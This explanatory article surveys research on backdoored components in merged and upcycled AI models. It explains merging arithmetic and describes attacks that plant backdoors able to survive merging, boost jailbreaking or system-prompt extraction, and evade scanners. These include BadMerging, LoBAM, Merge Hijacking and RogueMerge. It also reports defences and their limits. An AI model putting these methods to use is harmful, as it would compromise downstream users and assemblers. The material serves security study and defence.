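# Trojaned components in merged, upcycled and community-assembled AI models

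## How models are assembled from parts, and how a part can carry a backdoor

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model does its job well. Training a capable model from scratch is expensive, so most developers who want a specialised one start from a base model, a finished model that a company or laboratory has released. They then fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on examples of one task. This produces a new set of weights, called a checkpoint, which they can upload to a model hub, such as Hugging Face, the largest, for anyone to download.

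The supply of free checkpoints has given people a second way to make models, which is to download several and combine them. A component is a set of weights published for use in such a combination. It may be a whole fine-tuned checkpoint, a small add-on file called an adapter, or one of the parallel subnetworks, called experts, inside a larger model. The assembler, the person or organisation that combines the components, rarely knows much about how strangers made them. A trojaned component is one that somebody has altered so that a model built with it misbehaves in a way that ordinary tests of the component do not reveal.

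People routinely build models from parts made by strangers. *Model Merging* (2026) describes combining different fine-tunes of one base model as by far the most adopted kind of merging in the open-source community, often done by people who have no access to the data behind the fine-tunes. Merging a model that can code with one that works in Japanese can produce a model that codes in Japanese. In *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Unalignment Against Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) count more than 160 merged derivatives on Hugging Face of a single popular base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

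Merges are still a minority of the models on Hugging Face. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped family trees across 1.86 million models and found merges considerably rarer than other kinds of derivative, such as fine-tunes, adapters and quantised copies (the same model stored at lower precision). They could count only the parentage that uploaders had declared, so the real number of merges is presumably higher. Long chains of derivation also matter in practice, because models that have been through two or more rounds account for 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025).

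### Merging

Merging combines several models into one by arithmetic on their weights, without further training. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in terms of what fine-tuning changed. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave the name task vector to a fine-tuned model's weights minus the weights of its base model. With $\theta_{\text{base}}$ for the base model's weights and $\theta_i$ for those of the $i$-th fine-tuned model,

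$$\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_{\text{base}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \lambda_i \tau_i .$$

The assembler picks each coefficient $\lambda_i$, which sets how strongly component $i$ counts. Using a single component with coefficient 1 gives back the fine-tuned model. In a plain average of $N$ models, every coefficient equals $1/N$, so in an average of five models each component contributes a fifth of its change.

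*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains geometrically why averaging models' weights can work. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point tend to stay in one "basin", a connected region of weights where the error (the loss) is low, and a straight line between two of them stays inside it. For two models, the loss of the average exceeds the average of the two losses by at most $\frac{L}{8}\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2$, where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the models' weights and $L$ measures how sharply the loss curves. Two light fine-tunes of one base lie close together, so this bound is small. Models trained separately lie far apart and their internal units are in unrelated orders, so averaging mixes unrelated features. Assemblers therefore combine models that share an architecture and a base, and attackers know both this and which base models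 are popular.

Three merging methods recur in the security literature. Task Arithmetic uses the formula above almost unchanged. It sums the task vectors and scales them, usually by one shared coefficient that the assembler tunes on held-out examples. Ilharco and colleagues tried it on eight image-classification tasks. Merged pairs kept 98.9% of the specialised models' accuracy on average, and the best model made from all eight kept 91.2%.

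*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) introduced TIES, a method for merging components that change the same weight in opposite directions. TIES first keeps only the largest changes in each task vector (the top 20% in the published default) and sets the rest to zero. Then, for each weight, it chooses the sign, plus or minus, that has the larger total change across the components. Finally, it averages only the changes that agree with the chosen sign and adds the scaled result to the base.

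Song and Zheng call the second step majority voting, which is slightly misleading because votes are weighted by size, so one component with large changes can outweigh several with small ones. Suppose three components change one weight by +0.0018, −0.0006 and −0.0007, and all three changes survive the trimming. Two of the changes are negative, but the total of all three is positive, so TIES keeps only the +0.0018. A plain average would have given about +0.00017.

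DARE, introduced in *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), is a step that assemblers run before another merging method. It sets each entry of a task vector to zero at random with probability $p$ and multiplies the rest by $1/(1-p)$. An entry $\delta$ is kept with probability $1-p$, so its expected value is still $(1-p)\cdot\delta/(1-p)=\delta$. Yu and colleagues found that they could discard 90% of these weight changes, and in some models 99%, with little loss of ability. The method depends on fine-tuning having changed each weight only slightly, typically by less than 0.002. It fails on models that have gone through long further pre-training, where the changes reach about 0.03. The calculation is the same whatever a change is for, so on average DARE preserves unwanted changes as well as wanted ones, though a single random draw may damage either.

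All of these methods lose some performance. Yadav and colleagues merged fine-tuned versions of T5-large, a language model from Google. The separate models averaged 88.8 on their own tasks, and merging them by plain averaging lowered the score to 59.6. With a validation set for tuning, Task Arithmetic reached 73.3 and TIES 76.9. Merging applies the same arithmetic to hidden behaviour as to useful skills, so an attacker has to allow for comparable losses.

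### Adapters

A full fine-tuned checkpoint is as large as the base model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a far smaller format. Their method freezes each weight matrix $W$ and learns only a correction, which it stores as the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA .$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. The number $r$, the rank, is small. Take a 4096 × 4096 matrix, a common size in language models, and rank 16. The full matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. $B$ and $A$ hold 65,536 each, or 131,072 together, which is 1/128 of the full count. The product $BA$ is again a 4096 × 4096 matrix and can alter every entry of $W$, but only in a restricted pattern, since all its effects run through 16 intermediate values. (Implementations also multiply $BA$ by a fixed scaling constant.)

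A LoRA adapter is the file that holds these small matrices for all the adapted layers. Hu and colleagues cut a fine-tuned checkpoint of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by adapting only some of the matrices at rank 4. Files this small are easy to publish, collect and swap.

An assembler can keep an adapter separate and add its output to the base model's at run time, which makes it easy to switch between adapters, or compute $W + BA$ once and save the result, which avoids extra computation at run time. The saved model then has one ordinary matrix in place of the two parts. Anyone who still has the adapter can subtract $BA$ to recover the base, but it isn't possible to read off from the finished weights alone which part came from where. Because $BA$ is a change to the base model's weights, it is a restricted kind of task vector. The merging formula therefore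 applies to adapters as it does to checkpoints, with $\sum_i \lambda_i B_i A_i$ as the total change to a matrix.

### Experts and upcycling

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and pass each token through a stack of layers. Most layers contain an attention part, which relates a token to the others around it, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward part with several parallel versions, the experts, and sends each token through only a few. A small gating network makes the selection. In the notation of Fanì and Ersoy (2026), in *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models*, slightly simplified, a layer with $D$ experts computes

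$$\text{MoE}(x) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} g_d(x)\,E_d(x), \qquad g(x) = \text{Top-}k\big(\text{softmax}(W_g^{\top}x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers that represents the token at that point, and $E_d(x)$ is the output of expert $d$. The gating network's weights $W_g$ give every expert a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one. Top-$k$ keeps the $k$ largest shares and sets the others to zero, and experts with a zero share are not run on that token. Mixtral, an early open model of this type, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token.

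Upcycling means building a mixture-of-experts model out of existing dense models, in which every token passes through all the weights. In one of its two forms, the assembler takes a single checkpoint, copies its feed-forward part once per expert, adds a new gating network and continues training so that the copies diverge. All the experts therefore share one origin and inherit any defect in it.

An assembler can combine several fine-tuned models with a method called Branch-Train-miX, which keeps each model's feed-forward parts as a separate expert and averages the remaining weights, including attention. *MixtureKit* (Chamma, El Herraoui and Shang, 2025) presents a software library that automates this method. The assembler lists the Hugging Face identifiers of the chosen checkpoints in a short configuration, and one function call builds the combined model. The library also offers a related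 method, Branch-Train-Stitch, which leaves every source model whole and connects the models through small trained layers.

The gating network still has to learn which expert suits which token, usually through further training on data from all the domains. Fanì and Ersoy avoid this training by computing the gating weights directly, with a standard regression formula, from example texts labelled by domain. In one of their reasoning tests, the assembled model averaged 104% of the separate specialists' performance with no training after assembly.

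Upcycling from several checkpoints leaves a trojaned component's feed-forward part intact and scales down only the averaged weights, whereas merging scales down everything the component contributes and mixes it with the rest. But the feed-forward part acts only on tokens that the gating network sends to it, and Chamma and colleagues note that some experts receive hardly any, a fault that engineers call dead experts.

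### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Otherwise, the model works normally. The trigger may be a word, a phrase or a small patch in an image. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) survey a wider range in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, including long text templates, topics and cues that carry over between languages. They recommend thinking of a trigger as a class of input conditions rather than a single string.

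In older work on classifiers, the hidden behaviour was usually a wrong label, such as labelling a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the patch is in the picture. Chat models give attackers another target, because developers train them to refuse requests for dangerous help and a backdoor can switch those refusals off. Chen and colleagues study this case, which the literature calls backdoor unalignment.

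Researchers report two numbers for any such attack. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, measured with the trigger in place:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs that produce the attacker's outcome}}{\text{all triggered inputs tested}} .$$

Accuracy on clean inputs is the model's score on inputs without the trigger. It has to be read together with the attack success rate. If the attacker's target label is "speed limit", a classifier that gives that answer to everything has an attack success rate of 100%, but the first routine test would expose it. The attack success rate also has to be compared with the model's behavior without the trigger. If a chat model already complies with 30 of 100 harmful requests when no trigger is present, a rate of 35% with the trigger is hardly evidence of a backdoor. In assembled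 models, both measures can be taken on the component and on the finished model, and the results can differ a great deal.

Ordinary testing misses backdoors because test sets do not contain the trigger, and there are too many possible triggers to try them all. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word sequences.

### Malicious code, backdoors and openly harmful weights

News reports and even technical discussions often run together three different dangers of downloaded models.

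The first is malicious code in the model file. Some file formats, notably Python's pickle format, can contain instructions that run on the user's computer as soon as a program loads the file, and researchers have found such files on public hubs. The code targets the computer and can do harm before the model processes any input. Formats that store only numbers, such as safetensors, prevent this attack.

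A backdoor in a model's weights is hidden behaviour encoded in their numerical values, and it appears only in the model's output. The file is valid and may well be in safetensors format. Because the backdoor involves no code, a virus scanner has nothing to look for.

Weights can also be harmful without any trigger. Li and colleagues use the term "safety alignment drift" for a model that has moved away from its original safety behaviour across a broad range of inputs. This can happen without an attacker. In their experiments, fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples compromised the safety behaviour of some chat models. Other developers remove refusals deliberately and openly. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) drew on 12 public checkpoints for each base model, and the lists for two of Meta's Llama models each include one labelled "abliterated",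 the community's term for a model whose refusals have been removed. Such a component may well weaken a merged model's refusals, but anyone who tests the component with a few harmful requests before merging will notice the problem.

These categories can overlap, since one fine-tune can both plant a backdoor and weaken the model's general safety behaviour. A trojaned component need not contain a working backdoor on its own. The definition requires only that ordinary tests of the component miss what the finished model will do, and in some attacks, combining the parts brings out the hidden behaviour.

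### From upload to re-upload

To distribute a trojaned component, an attacker fine-tunes a public base model or edits its weights directly, then uploads the result to a model hub under an attractive description. In Chen and colleagues' scenario, the attacker describes the model as specialised in safety. The hub may then inspect the upload. Chen and colleagues assume that the hub checks models for backdoors and releases those that pass, but does not try to repair any.

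Next, an assembler who wants that specialisation downloads the component, perhaps checks its benchmark scores, and merges it with others. If the merged model scores well, the assembler uploads it. Other people then fine-tune it, quantise it or merge it again. Laufer and colleagues found family trees nearly 40 generations deep, in which a derivative's description is on average about half as long as its parent's. A user several steps along may never see the name of the original component.

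The attacker takes no part in any of this after the first upload, but the backdoor works only if the trigger appears in the finished model's input. The attacker can type the trigger into a public service that runs the model, place it in a document or web page that the model will read, or choose a trigger that ordinary users are likely to write anyway.

In the usual threat model, meaning the set of assumptions about what an attacker can do and know, the attacker has complete control over one component: its training data, its training method and its final weights. The base model and the architecture are known as well. Three things normally are not. The attacker does not know which other components will go into the merge, what coefficients the assembler will choose, or which merging method the assembler will use. Separating the attacker's component $a$ from the rest in the merging formula shows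 why this matters:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda_a \tau_a + \sum_{i \neq a} \lambda_i \tau_i .$$

A small $\lambda_a$ shrinks the planted change. The final sum shifts the model in a direction the attacker cannot predict. TIES may trim parts of $\tau_a$ or overrule their signs, and DARE deletes entries at random. Chen and colleagues also treat the hub's detection method as unknown to the attacker.

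An attacker can still make good guesses about the merge, because merging methods come with published default settings and many assemblers rely on the same few toolkits. Some experiments assume an attacker with more knowledge or control than this, even control of every component in the merge, an assumption that Chen and colleagues consider less realistic. An attack success rate from such a study does not apply to an attacker who has uploaded one file and can only wait for someone to use it.

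The attacker also cannot be sure that anyone will pick the component. To improve their own text classifiers, Ilharco and colleagues found 427 compatible checkpoints on Hugging Face, tried adding the task vector of each, and, for each task, kept the one that scored best on held-out data. The average gain was half a percentage point. This kind of selection favors components that do their advertised job well, so an attacker has good reason to build one that does.

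## Backdoors that survive merging

Merging may remove a trojaned component's backdoor, but the first papers to test this seemed to contradict each other. Early in 2024, one group found that merging removes most of a backdoor's effect and recommended it as a defence. By the end of the year, two other groups had put backdoors into merged models with success rates above 90%. All of this work studies backdoors contained entirely in one component, which work differently from backdoors that appear only after merging.

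### The case for dilution

*Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) proposes averaging a suspect model with others that do the same job and using the result. The method is meant for someone who has downloaded a model and suspects a backdoor, but has neither the training data nor any idea of the trigger. People already merge models to improve performance, so the protection would require no extra work.

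Most of their experiments used BERT-base, an older and much smaller language model from Google, fine-tuned as a text classifier. They planted five known kinds of backdoor, one per model. On SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, the five models had attack success rates of 81.5% to 100%. Averaging each with one clean model lowered the rates to 34.7–66.1%. Averaging all five with the clean model lowered them to 3.9–47.5%. Accuracy on ordinary sentences was then 92.9%, slightly higher than for the backdoored models separately.

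The 47.5% success rate overstates the backdoor's effect. The same attack had a 41.4% rate on the clean model alone, because the altered sentences are hard to classify. Across the five attacks, the mean success rate was 23.1% for the six-model average and 18.4% for the clean model. On three other datasets, the gap between the two ranged from under one percentage point (news topics) to eleven (matching questions with answers).

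The mixture of five backdoored models and one clean one was nearly safe because each backdoor had its own trigger. For any given trigger, only one of the six models had learned the malicious response. Two components with the same backdoor would presumably have reinforced each other.

The merging method made little difference, with TIES giving a mean of 22.8%. The effect also held for larger models. On the film reviews, the success rate of a backdoor triggered by rare words fell to 7% in Llama 2 7B and 5% in Mistral 7B. Arora and colleagues also tested a language model that wrote an attacker's chosen text in response to 98.5% of triggered prompts. Averaging it with one clean model reduced the rate to 2%. Adding one clean model had weakened the backdoor far less in the film-review classifiers, an early sign that backdoors in text generation are more fragile.

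Merging was a much weaker defense when the backdoored model had only one partner and that partner was a poor match. Averaging the film-review model with a clean model trained on longer reviews from IMDB left the rare-word backdoor with a success rate of 99.5%, and a partner trained on Amazon reviews left it at 78%. The rate fell to 13.1% only when three outside models were merged in together. The backdoor also survived, with a success rate of 67.3%, when the backdoored model had gone through its training data nine times and its clean partner only three, probably because longer training had moved the backdoored model's weights further from the base.

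A more basic limit is that none of the five attacks was designed to withstand averaging. All of them came from earlier research in which the victim uses the backdoored model unmodified.

### A worked example

Suppose a backdoor has strength 1.0 in the uploaded component and needs a strength of 0.6 to fire. If merging multiplies the strength by the component's coefficient, a plain average of two models leaves 0.5 and an average of four leaves 0.25, so the backdoor fails in both. An attacker who expects this can triple the backdoor's strength before uploading the component.

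| Models in the average | Coefficient | Ordinary backdoor | Scaled threefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the component itself) | 1 | 1.0, fires | 3.0, fires |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.5, fails | 1.5, fires |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25, fails | 0.75, fires |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.17, fails | 0.5, fails |

Scaling makes the component easier to detect. If the attacker multiplies the whole task vector by three, its length triples, and anyone who compares the sizes of the components will notice. Scaling only the malicious part is less conspicuous. Suppose the useful part of the task vector has length 2 and the backdoor part has length 1, at right angles to it. The total length is $\sqrt{2^2+1^2}\approx 2.24$. Tripling only the backdoor part increases the total to $\sqrt{2^2+3^2}\approx 3.61$, which is 1.6 times the original length.

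The example is crude because real backdoors do not switch on at a sharp threshold, and the other components can work for or against the backdoor, as the IMDB result suggests. Still, it suggests two ways an attacker could make a backdoor survive merging, which are to raise its strength or to lower the strength it needs. Researchers have since built attacks of both kinds.

### Attacks on merged image classifiers

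In *BadMerging*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) first found the same dilution in a different field. They merged six versions of CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by matching it to the closest text description of a class. Each version was fine-tuned for a different image task, and the researchers gave one of them a backdoor. As in the usual threat model, the attacker controls that component and cannot see the rest of the merge.

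Four older attacks succeeded 89% to 100% of the time on the component alone. After merging, all four succeeded less than 30% of the time under each of five merging methods. The success rate of BadNets, the best known of the four, fell from 100% to 5% or less.

To find out why, Zhang and colleagues tracked the model's internal representations of triggered images as they lowered the attacker's merging coefficient from 1 to 0. At 1, the representations formed a tight cluster inside the model's region for the attacker's target class. As the coefficient fell, each one moved steadily back towards the region that matched the image's real content. Merging methods use small coefficients (0.3 is a common choice for Task Arithmetic, regardless of how many models are merged), and at those values most of the representations had already left the target region.

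The BadMerging attack is designed to work at every merging coefficient from 0 to 1. At 0, the attacker's component contributes nothing, so the trigger must mislead the unmodified base model by itself, as some specially computed image patterns can. At 1, ordinary backdoor training is enough. The attack also trains for the values in between, because an image can leave the target region at an intermediate coefficient even if it is inside the region at both 0 and 1. In the worked example, the trigger pattern would provide part of the effect, so the backdoor could be weaker.

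The attack needed both the pattern and the backdoor to work reliably. In the merged models, the pattern without the backdoor succeeded on 11% to 52% of images, and the backdoor without the pattern on at most 22%. Together they succeeded on 96.7% to 100%, and the merged model's accuracy on clean images stayed within about 0.2 percentage points of that of a clean merge.

BadMerging can also attack tasks that other people contributed. An attacker who supplies a model for recognising everyday objects can make the merged model read other road signs as stop signs, even though someone else supplied the road-sign component. The attacker needs only a few pictures of the target class. Success rates for these attacks were mostly above 90%. Merging more components weakened the attack slightly, and with eight components the success rate on the attacker's own task was 92.5%.

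Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoBAM*, asked whether an attacker with little computing power could also plant a backdoor that survives merging. BadMerging relied on full fine-tuning. When they replaced this with LoRA, the attack's success rate fell from about 98% to between 30% and 59%. They suspected that LoRA changed the weights too little. Full fine-tuning had moved the malicious model's weights a distance of 129 to 172 from the base model's, while LoRA had moved them only 4 to 9.

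The LoBAM attack addresses this by amplifying the backdoor. The attacker trains a clean and a backdoored version of the same component, takes the difference between them, which should consist mostly of the backdoor, and enlarges only that difference. The attack succeeded on about 98% of triggered images in most tests, but on only 71% to 90% with AdaMerging, a method that learns separate coefficients from unlabelled data. When the entire malicious model was enlarged by more than a factor of two instead, the success rate dropped below 1%. The worked example therefore overstates how well an attacker would do by scaling up the whole model.

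To see how conspicuous the amplification was, Yin and colleagues also measured the component's distance from the base model. It grew with the amplification factor, from about 35 at the lowest setting to 158 at the highest, compared with 62 for a typical benign component. An attacker could therefore choose a moderate factor and stay below the benign figure. But the benign models in that comparison had been fully fine-tuned, which moves weights a long way. Among components also trained with LoRA, an upload at a distance of 50 would probably be easy to spot.

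### From image classifiers to language models

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to large language models in *Merge Hijacking*. They used Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B with four merging methods, including Task Arithmetic and DARE. The threat model was the same. Because the attacker cannot know what correct answers to other people's tasks look like, the backdoor makes the model produce one fixed word whatever the question. To keep the backdoor from depending on any one task, they isolated the weight change it causes across several unrelated tasks and amplified that change.

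In merges of three components, the attack success rate was above 90% for every model and method. On Llama-3-8B it ranged from 91.8% to 100%, and clean accuracy stayed close to that of an ordinary merge. The attack success rate stayed at 100% as the number of merged tasks rose from two to six. The merging coefficient mattered more than the number of tasks. With three components, the attack still did well at a coefficient of 0.2, below the equal share of 0.33, but weakened at lower values.

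The older attacks did badly in the same tests. BadNets' success rate fell from 100% before merging to 0% after it. BadMerging didn't work even in the unmerged component, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to its reliance on features of image encoders. With moderate amplification, LoBAM's success rate fell to almost zero after merging. More amplification raised it to 100%, but the uploaded component then scored 0% on its intended task, so any assembler who tested it would have rejected it.

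Amplification had a drawback in Merge Hijacking as well. The strongest setting reduced accuracy on one of the other contributors' tasks from 84.6% to 69.8%, so the attacker has to use a much weaker one.

Yuan and colleagues tried three general-purpose defences. Rewording every input with another language model sometimes removed the trigger and cut the attack's success rate to about 40%. Fine-tuning on a few hundred clean examples and then pruning weights left the rate at 100%. CleanGen, which checks each output token against a second model and replaces suspicious ones, completely stopped the backdoor from producing its fixed word, but it also cut accuracy on a hate-speech task from 84.8% to 56.8%. When the backdoor flipped the correct label instead, the attack still succeeded against CleanGen about 70% of the time.

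Most of these tests used language models for classification tasks, such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, where the answer is a word or two. The attack also worked in the paper's merge of mathematics and coding models, but the main evidence comes from tasks with short answers.

### Why text generation is harder to attack

A small shift in a classifier's weights rarely changes which option it chooses from a short list. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so a small shift can change one token and, through it, the rest of the text.

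Small drops in per-token accuracy compound when a backdoor must produce an exact output of several tokens. If a component gets each token right with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, it produces the attacker's exact ten-token output about 90% of the time. If merging lowers the probability per token to 90%, the whole output is right only about 35% of the time. For a one-token output, the same change would lower the success rate from 99% to 90%.

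*RogueMerge* (Zhang, He and colleagues, June 2026), which has the same lead author as *BadMerging*, tested the earlier attacks on merged models that write longer text. Its default merge combined four versions of Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned for following instructions, mathematics, multilingual questions and medicine. The backdoor's target was a web address that the model had to reproduce exactly. Merge Hijacking's backdoor and one planted by ordinary fine-tuning both worked perfectly in the component but had a success rate of 0% after merging.

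That is far below the 90% or more that Yuan and colleagues measured, but the two set-ups differ in more than the length of the target. Yuan and colleagues trained each benign component on 500 examples and Zhang and colleagues on 20,000, so these components probably disturbed the backdoor more in the later study. Zhang and colleagues also had to adapt a rival attack to their own tasks. Researchers seldom tune a rival attack as carefully as their own, although Zhang and colleagues report that further tuning made little difference. Merge Hijacking's result is best read as holding for short answers and lightly trained components.

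### Optimising for a merge the attacker cannot see

In ordinary fine-tuning an attacker looks for a task vector $\tau_a$ that makes the malicious behaviour work in the component itself. If $L$ measures how far the model is from doing what the attacker wants, this means minimising $L(\theta_{\text{base}}+\tau_a)$. But nobody is going to run the component by itself. RogueMerge minimises something closer to the loss in the finished model:

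$$\min_{\tau_a}\; \mathbb{E}_{\lambda_a}\Big[\max_{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert\le\delta} L\big(\theta_{\text{base}}+\lambda_a\tau_a+\varepsilon\big)\Big].$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over a plausible range of values for the coefficient $\lambda_a$. The term $\varepsilon$ represents the effect of the other components on the attack. Since the attacker cannot know this effect, the formula uses the most damaging disturbance up to a size $\delta$. A task vector that scores well on this measure lies in a flat region, where moderate changes to the weights leave the malicious behaviour intact.

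Amplification strengthens a backdoor so that enough of it remains after dilution. Optimising for an unknown merge instead lowers the strength the backdoor needs to fire. If the threshold in the worked example drops from 0.6 to 0.2, an unscaled backdoor still fires in an average of four models, because its strength there is 0.25. The attacker then doesn't need an unusually large task vector.

Components for different tasks hardly interfere with each other, which helps the attacker. Zhang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between malicious and benign task vectors, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The averages were −0.01 for backdoors and 0.006 for jailbreaking, so the other components seldom directly counteract the attack. Attacks prepared with random noise instead of the worst-case disturbance did much worse, because a random change to millions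 of weights almost never falls along the few directions that matter.

A second part of the method makes the attack depend less on the exact wording of the attacker's training prompts. On jailbreaking prompts similar to those used in training, ordinary fine-tuning had a success rate of 4% after merging. Allowing for the unknown merge raised the rate to 42%, and adding robustness to wording raised it to 76%.

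### What RogueMerge achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested four threats, six merging methods and more than 170 merged models. Only one of the threats is a backdoor in the usual sense. The other three make the merged model more susceptible to known attacks: prompt injection, in which text inside the input overrides the user's instructions; jailbreaking, in which a prompt gets the model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse; and system prompt extraction, in which the model reveals the hidden instructions its operator gave it.

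The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over four of the merging methods. The first figure in each cell is for the kind of prompts the attacker had trained on, and the second is for other kinds.

| Threat | Merge without attack | Ordinary fine-tuning | Merge Hijacking | LoBAM | RogueMerge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 22.5 / 51.9 | 100 / 99.3 |
| Prompt injection | 29.5 / 34.6 | 42.8 / 39.0 | 43.3 / 42.0 | 42.3 / 44.4 | 48.3 / 47.3 |
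| Jailbreaking | 2.0 / 27.0 | 3.0 / 39.9 | 3.8 / 40.8 | 18.5 / 53.5 | 77.3 / 68.3 |
| System prompt extraction | 7.8 / 8.0 | 11.0 / 14.4 | 16.3 / 20.6 | 39.8 / 39.4 | 78.0 / 78.9 |

The backdoor result is the clearest because the clean merge starts at zero. The gain for prompt injection is small. A clean merge already followed about a third of the injected instructions, and all four attacks raised that share by a similar amount. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited ability, because an injection counts as a success only if the model also carries out the instruction correctly.

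LoBAM's backdoor figures were well above zero, but they again depended on an implausible upload, a component that followed instructions less well than the untouched base model. RogueMerge's component scored slightly higher than a clean one, and using it also improved the merged model. With Task Arithmetic, the clean merge averaged 123% of the base model's performance and the backdoored merge averaged 132%. The attacker's training includes a term that preserves useful skills under simulated merging, which seems to make the component more useful in merges generally.

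The attack also worked on other base models, though with some loss of effectiveness. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the backdoor succeeded on 73% of prompts from the attacker's own task and 88.7% of other prompts. When the components were mismatched, with the benign ones coming from a version of Llama-3 further trained on astronomy, the success rate was 84.3%.

Merging more components or giving the attacker's component a smaller coefficient weakened the attack. The jailbreak success rate fell to 63.8% in merges of five components, from as much as 88% in smaller merges. Zhang and colleagues varied the attacker's coefficient between 0.25 and 0.4 and found lower success at the bottom of that range. They consider a coefficient as low as 0.1 unrealistic because the component would add too little of its skill to be worth including.

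### Defences tested against RogueMerge

Zhang and colleagues tested the defences on merges made with Task Arithmetic. The most direct is norm clipping, which targets amplified attacks by shrinking any task vector longer than a set limit. They also tried fine-tuning the suspect component on clean instructions before merging, and distillation, which trains the component to imitate the outputs of a smaller Llama model.

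Each cell below gives the attack success rate over all prompts, in per cent, followed in brackets by the merged model's performance as a percentage of the base model's. The rates for the unattacked merge are weighted averages of its results on the separate prompt sets.

| Defence | Backdoor | Prompt injection | Jailbreaking | System prompt extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge without attack | 0 (123) | 34 (123) | 14 (123) | 7 (123) |
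| Attack, no defence | 99.3 (132) | 49 (133) | 69.8 (128) | 78 (129) |
| Clipping at 1.5 | 80 (130) | 45.3 (128) | 46.5 (117) | 67.7 (126) |
| Clipping at 1.0 | 40.5 (123) | 44 (128) | 40.3 (115) | 68.3 (126) |
| Clipping at 0.5 | 0 (112) | 36.7 (121) | 29.5 (114) | 66 (112) |
| Fine-tuning | 98.3 (132) | 49 (134) | 58.3 (128) | 77.3 (128) |
| Distillation | 59.8 (130) | 45 (135) | 65.5 (126) | 74 (128) |

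Zhang and colleagues consider the performance loss from clipping prohibitive. For the backdoor, that judgment depends partly on the baseline. Clipping at 1.0 cuts the backdoor's success rate by more than half and lowers performance from 132 to 123, the same as a clean merge, so the assembler loses only the gain that came with the attack. Removing the backdoor altogether lowers performance to 112, well below a clean merge. Clipping is also more effective against prompt injection than it looks, because even an unattacked merge has a rate of 34%. Clipping at 0.5 brings the rate to 36.7% and leaves performance nearly normal. It does almost nothing against system prompt extraction at any setting.

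Fine-tuning barely weakened the backdoor. Distillation cut its success rate by about 40 percentage points with little loss of performance, but a backdoor that works on 60% of attempts is still useful to an attacker who can try more than once.

Attempts to detect the component also failed. The malicious task vector was no further from the others than benign ones are from each other. For jailbreaking, its average cosine distance was 0.9634, within the benign range of 0.9625 to 0.9798. BAIT, a scanner that tries to reconstruct a backdoor's target output, gave the true target a score of 0.38, far below its detection threshold of 0.85. Zhang and colleagues think training under simulated merges blurs the statistical signal that BAIT depends on. A second scanner, GenLLMGuard, did not include the trigger in its top 20 guesses.

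Defenders can check for the threats other than the backdoor more simply, by sending the component jailbreaks or injected instructions and counting how often they work. Zhang and colleagues concede that this exposes the standard version of their attack, but they also built a version in which the weakness appears only when a trigger is present. Without the trigger, the jailbreaks and injected instructions succeeded at rates within about two percentage points of those for a clean component. With it, the rates stayed within about four points of those for the standard attack. This version turns the other threats into backdoors as well, so the defender must again search for an unknown trigger.

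Pruning the weights most involved in the malicious behaviour, identified using prompts like the attacker's, halved system prompt extraction to 37.3% but left jailbreaking at 63%. None of these defences was designed to repair merged models, and the tests did not combine them. The tests also did not let the attacker adapt to most of the defences, so the figures could be higher or lower under other conditions.

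### When merging removes a backdoor

The early disagreement was mostly about what attackers were assumed to do. Zhang and colleagues noted in *BadMerging* that their results agreed with the "free lunch" result, since both groups had seen existing backdoors fail after merging. Those backdoors were designed for models that would be used unchanged. Averaging reliably weakens such a backdoor when the model is merged with several others that were trained for a closely matching task, for about as long, and don't have the same trigger. With only one other model, the outcome is unpredictable.

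If the attacker has prepared for merging, the backdoor usually survives at the coefficients that assemblers normally use. The evidence is strongest for merges of two to eight image classifiers and of up to five language models that share a base model or something close to it. An assembler who knows nothing about the attacker can't tell whether the attacker prepared for merging, so the finished model still needs to be tested.

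Whether merging weakens a backdoor also depends on the purpose of the merge. Arora and colleagues averaged models that all did the same job, so giving each a small coefficient weakened a backdoor found in only one of them while preserving the skill they all shared. An assembler who wants mathematics from one component and medicine from another has less room to do this, because a coefficient that weakens a backdoor also weakens the skill that came with it. Averaging many models for one task is therefore the more promising defence, but even then BadMerging's success rate stayed above 90% in image classifiers. None of these studies tested an attack like RogueMerge against a large average of language models trained for the same task.

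## Parts that are harmless alone and harmful together

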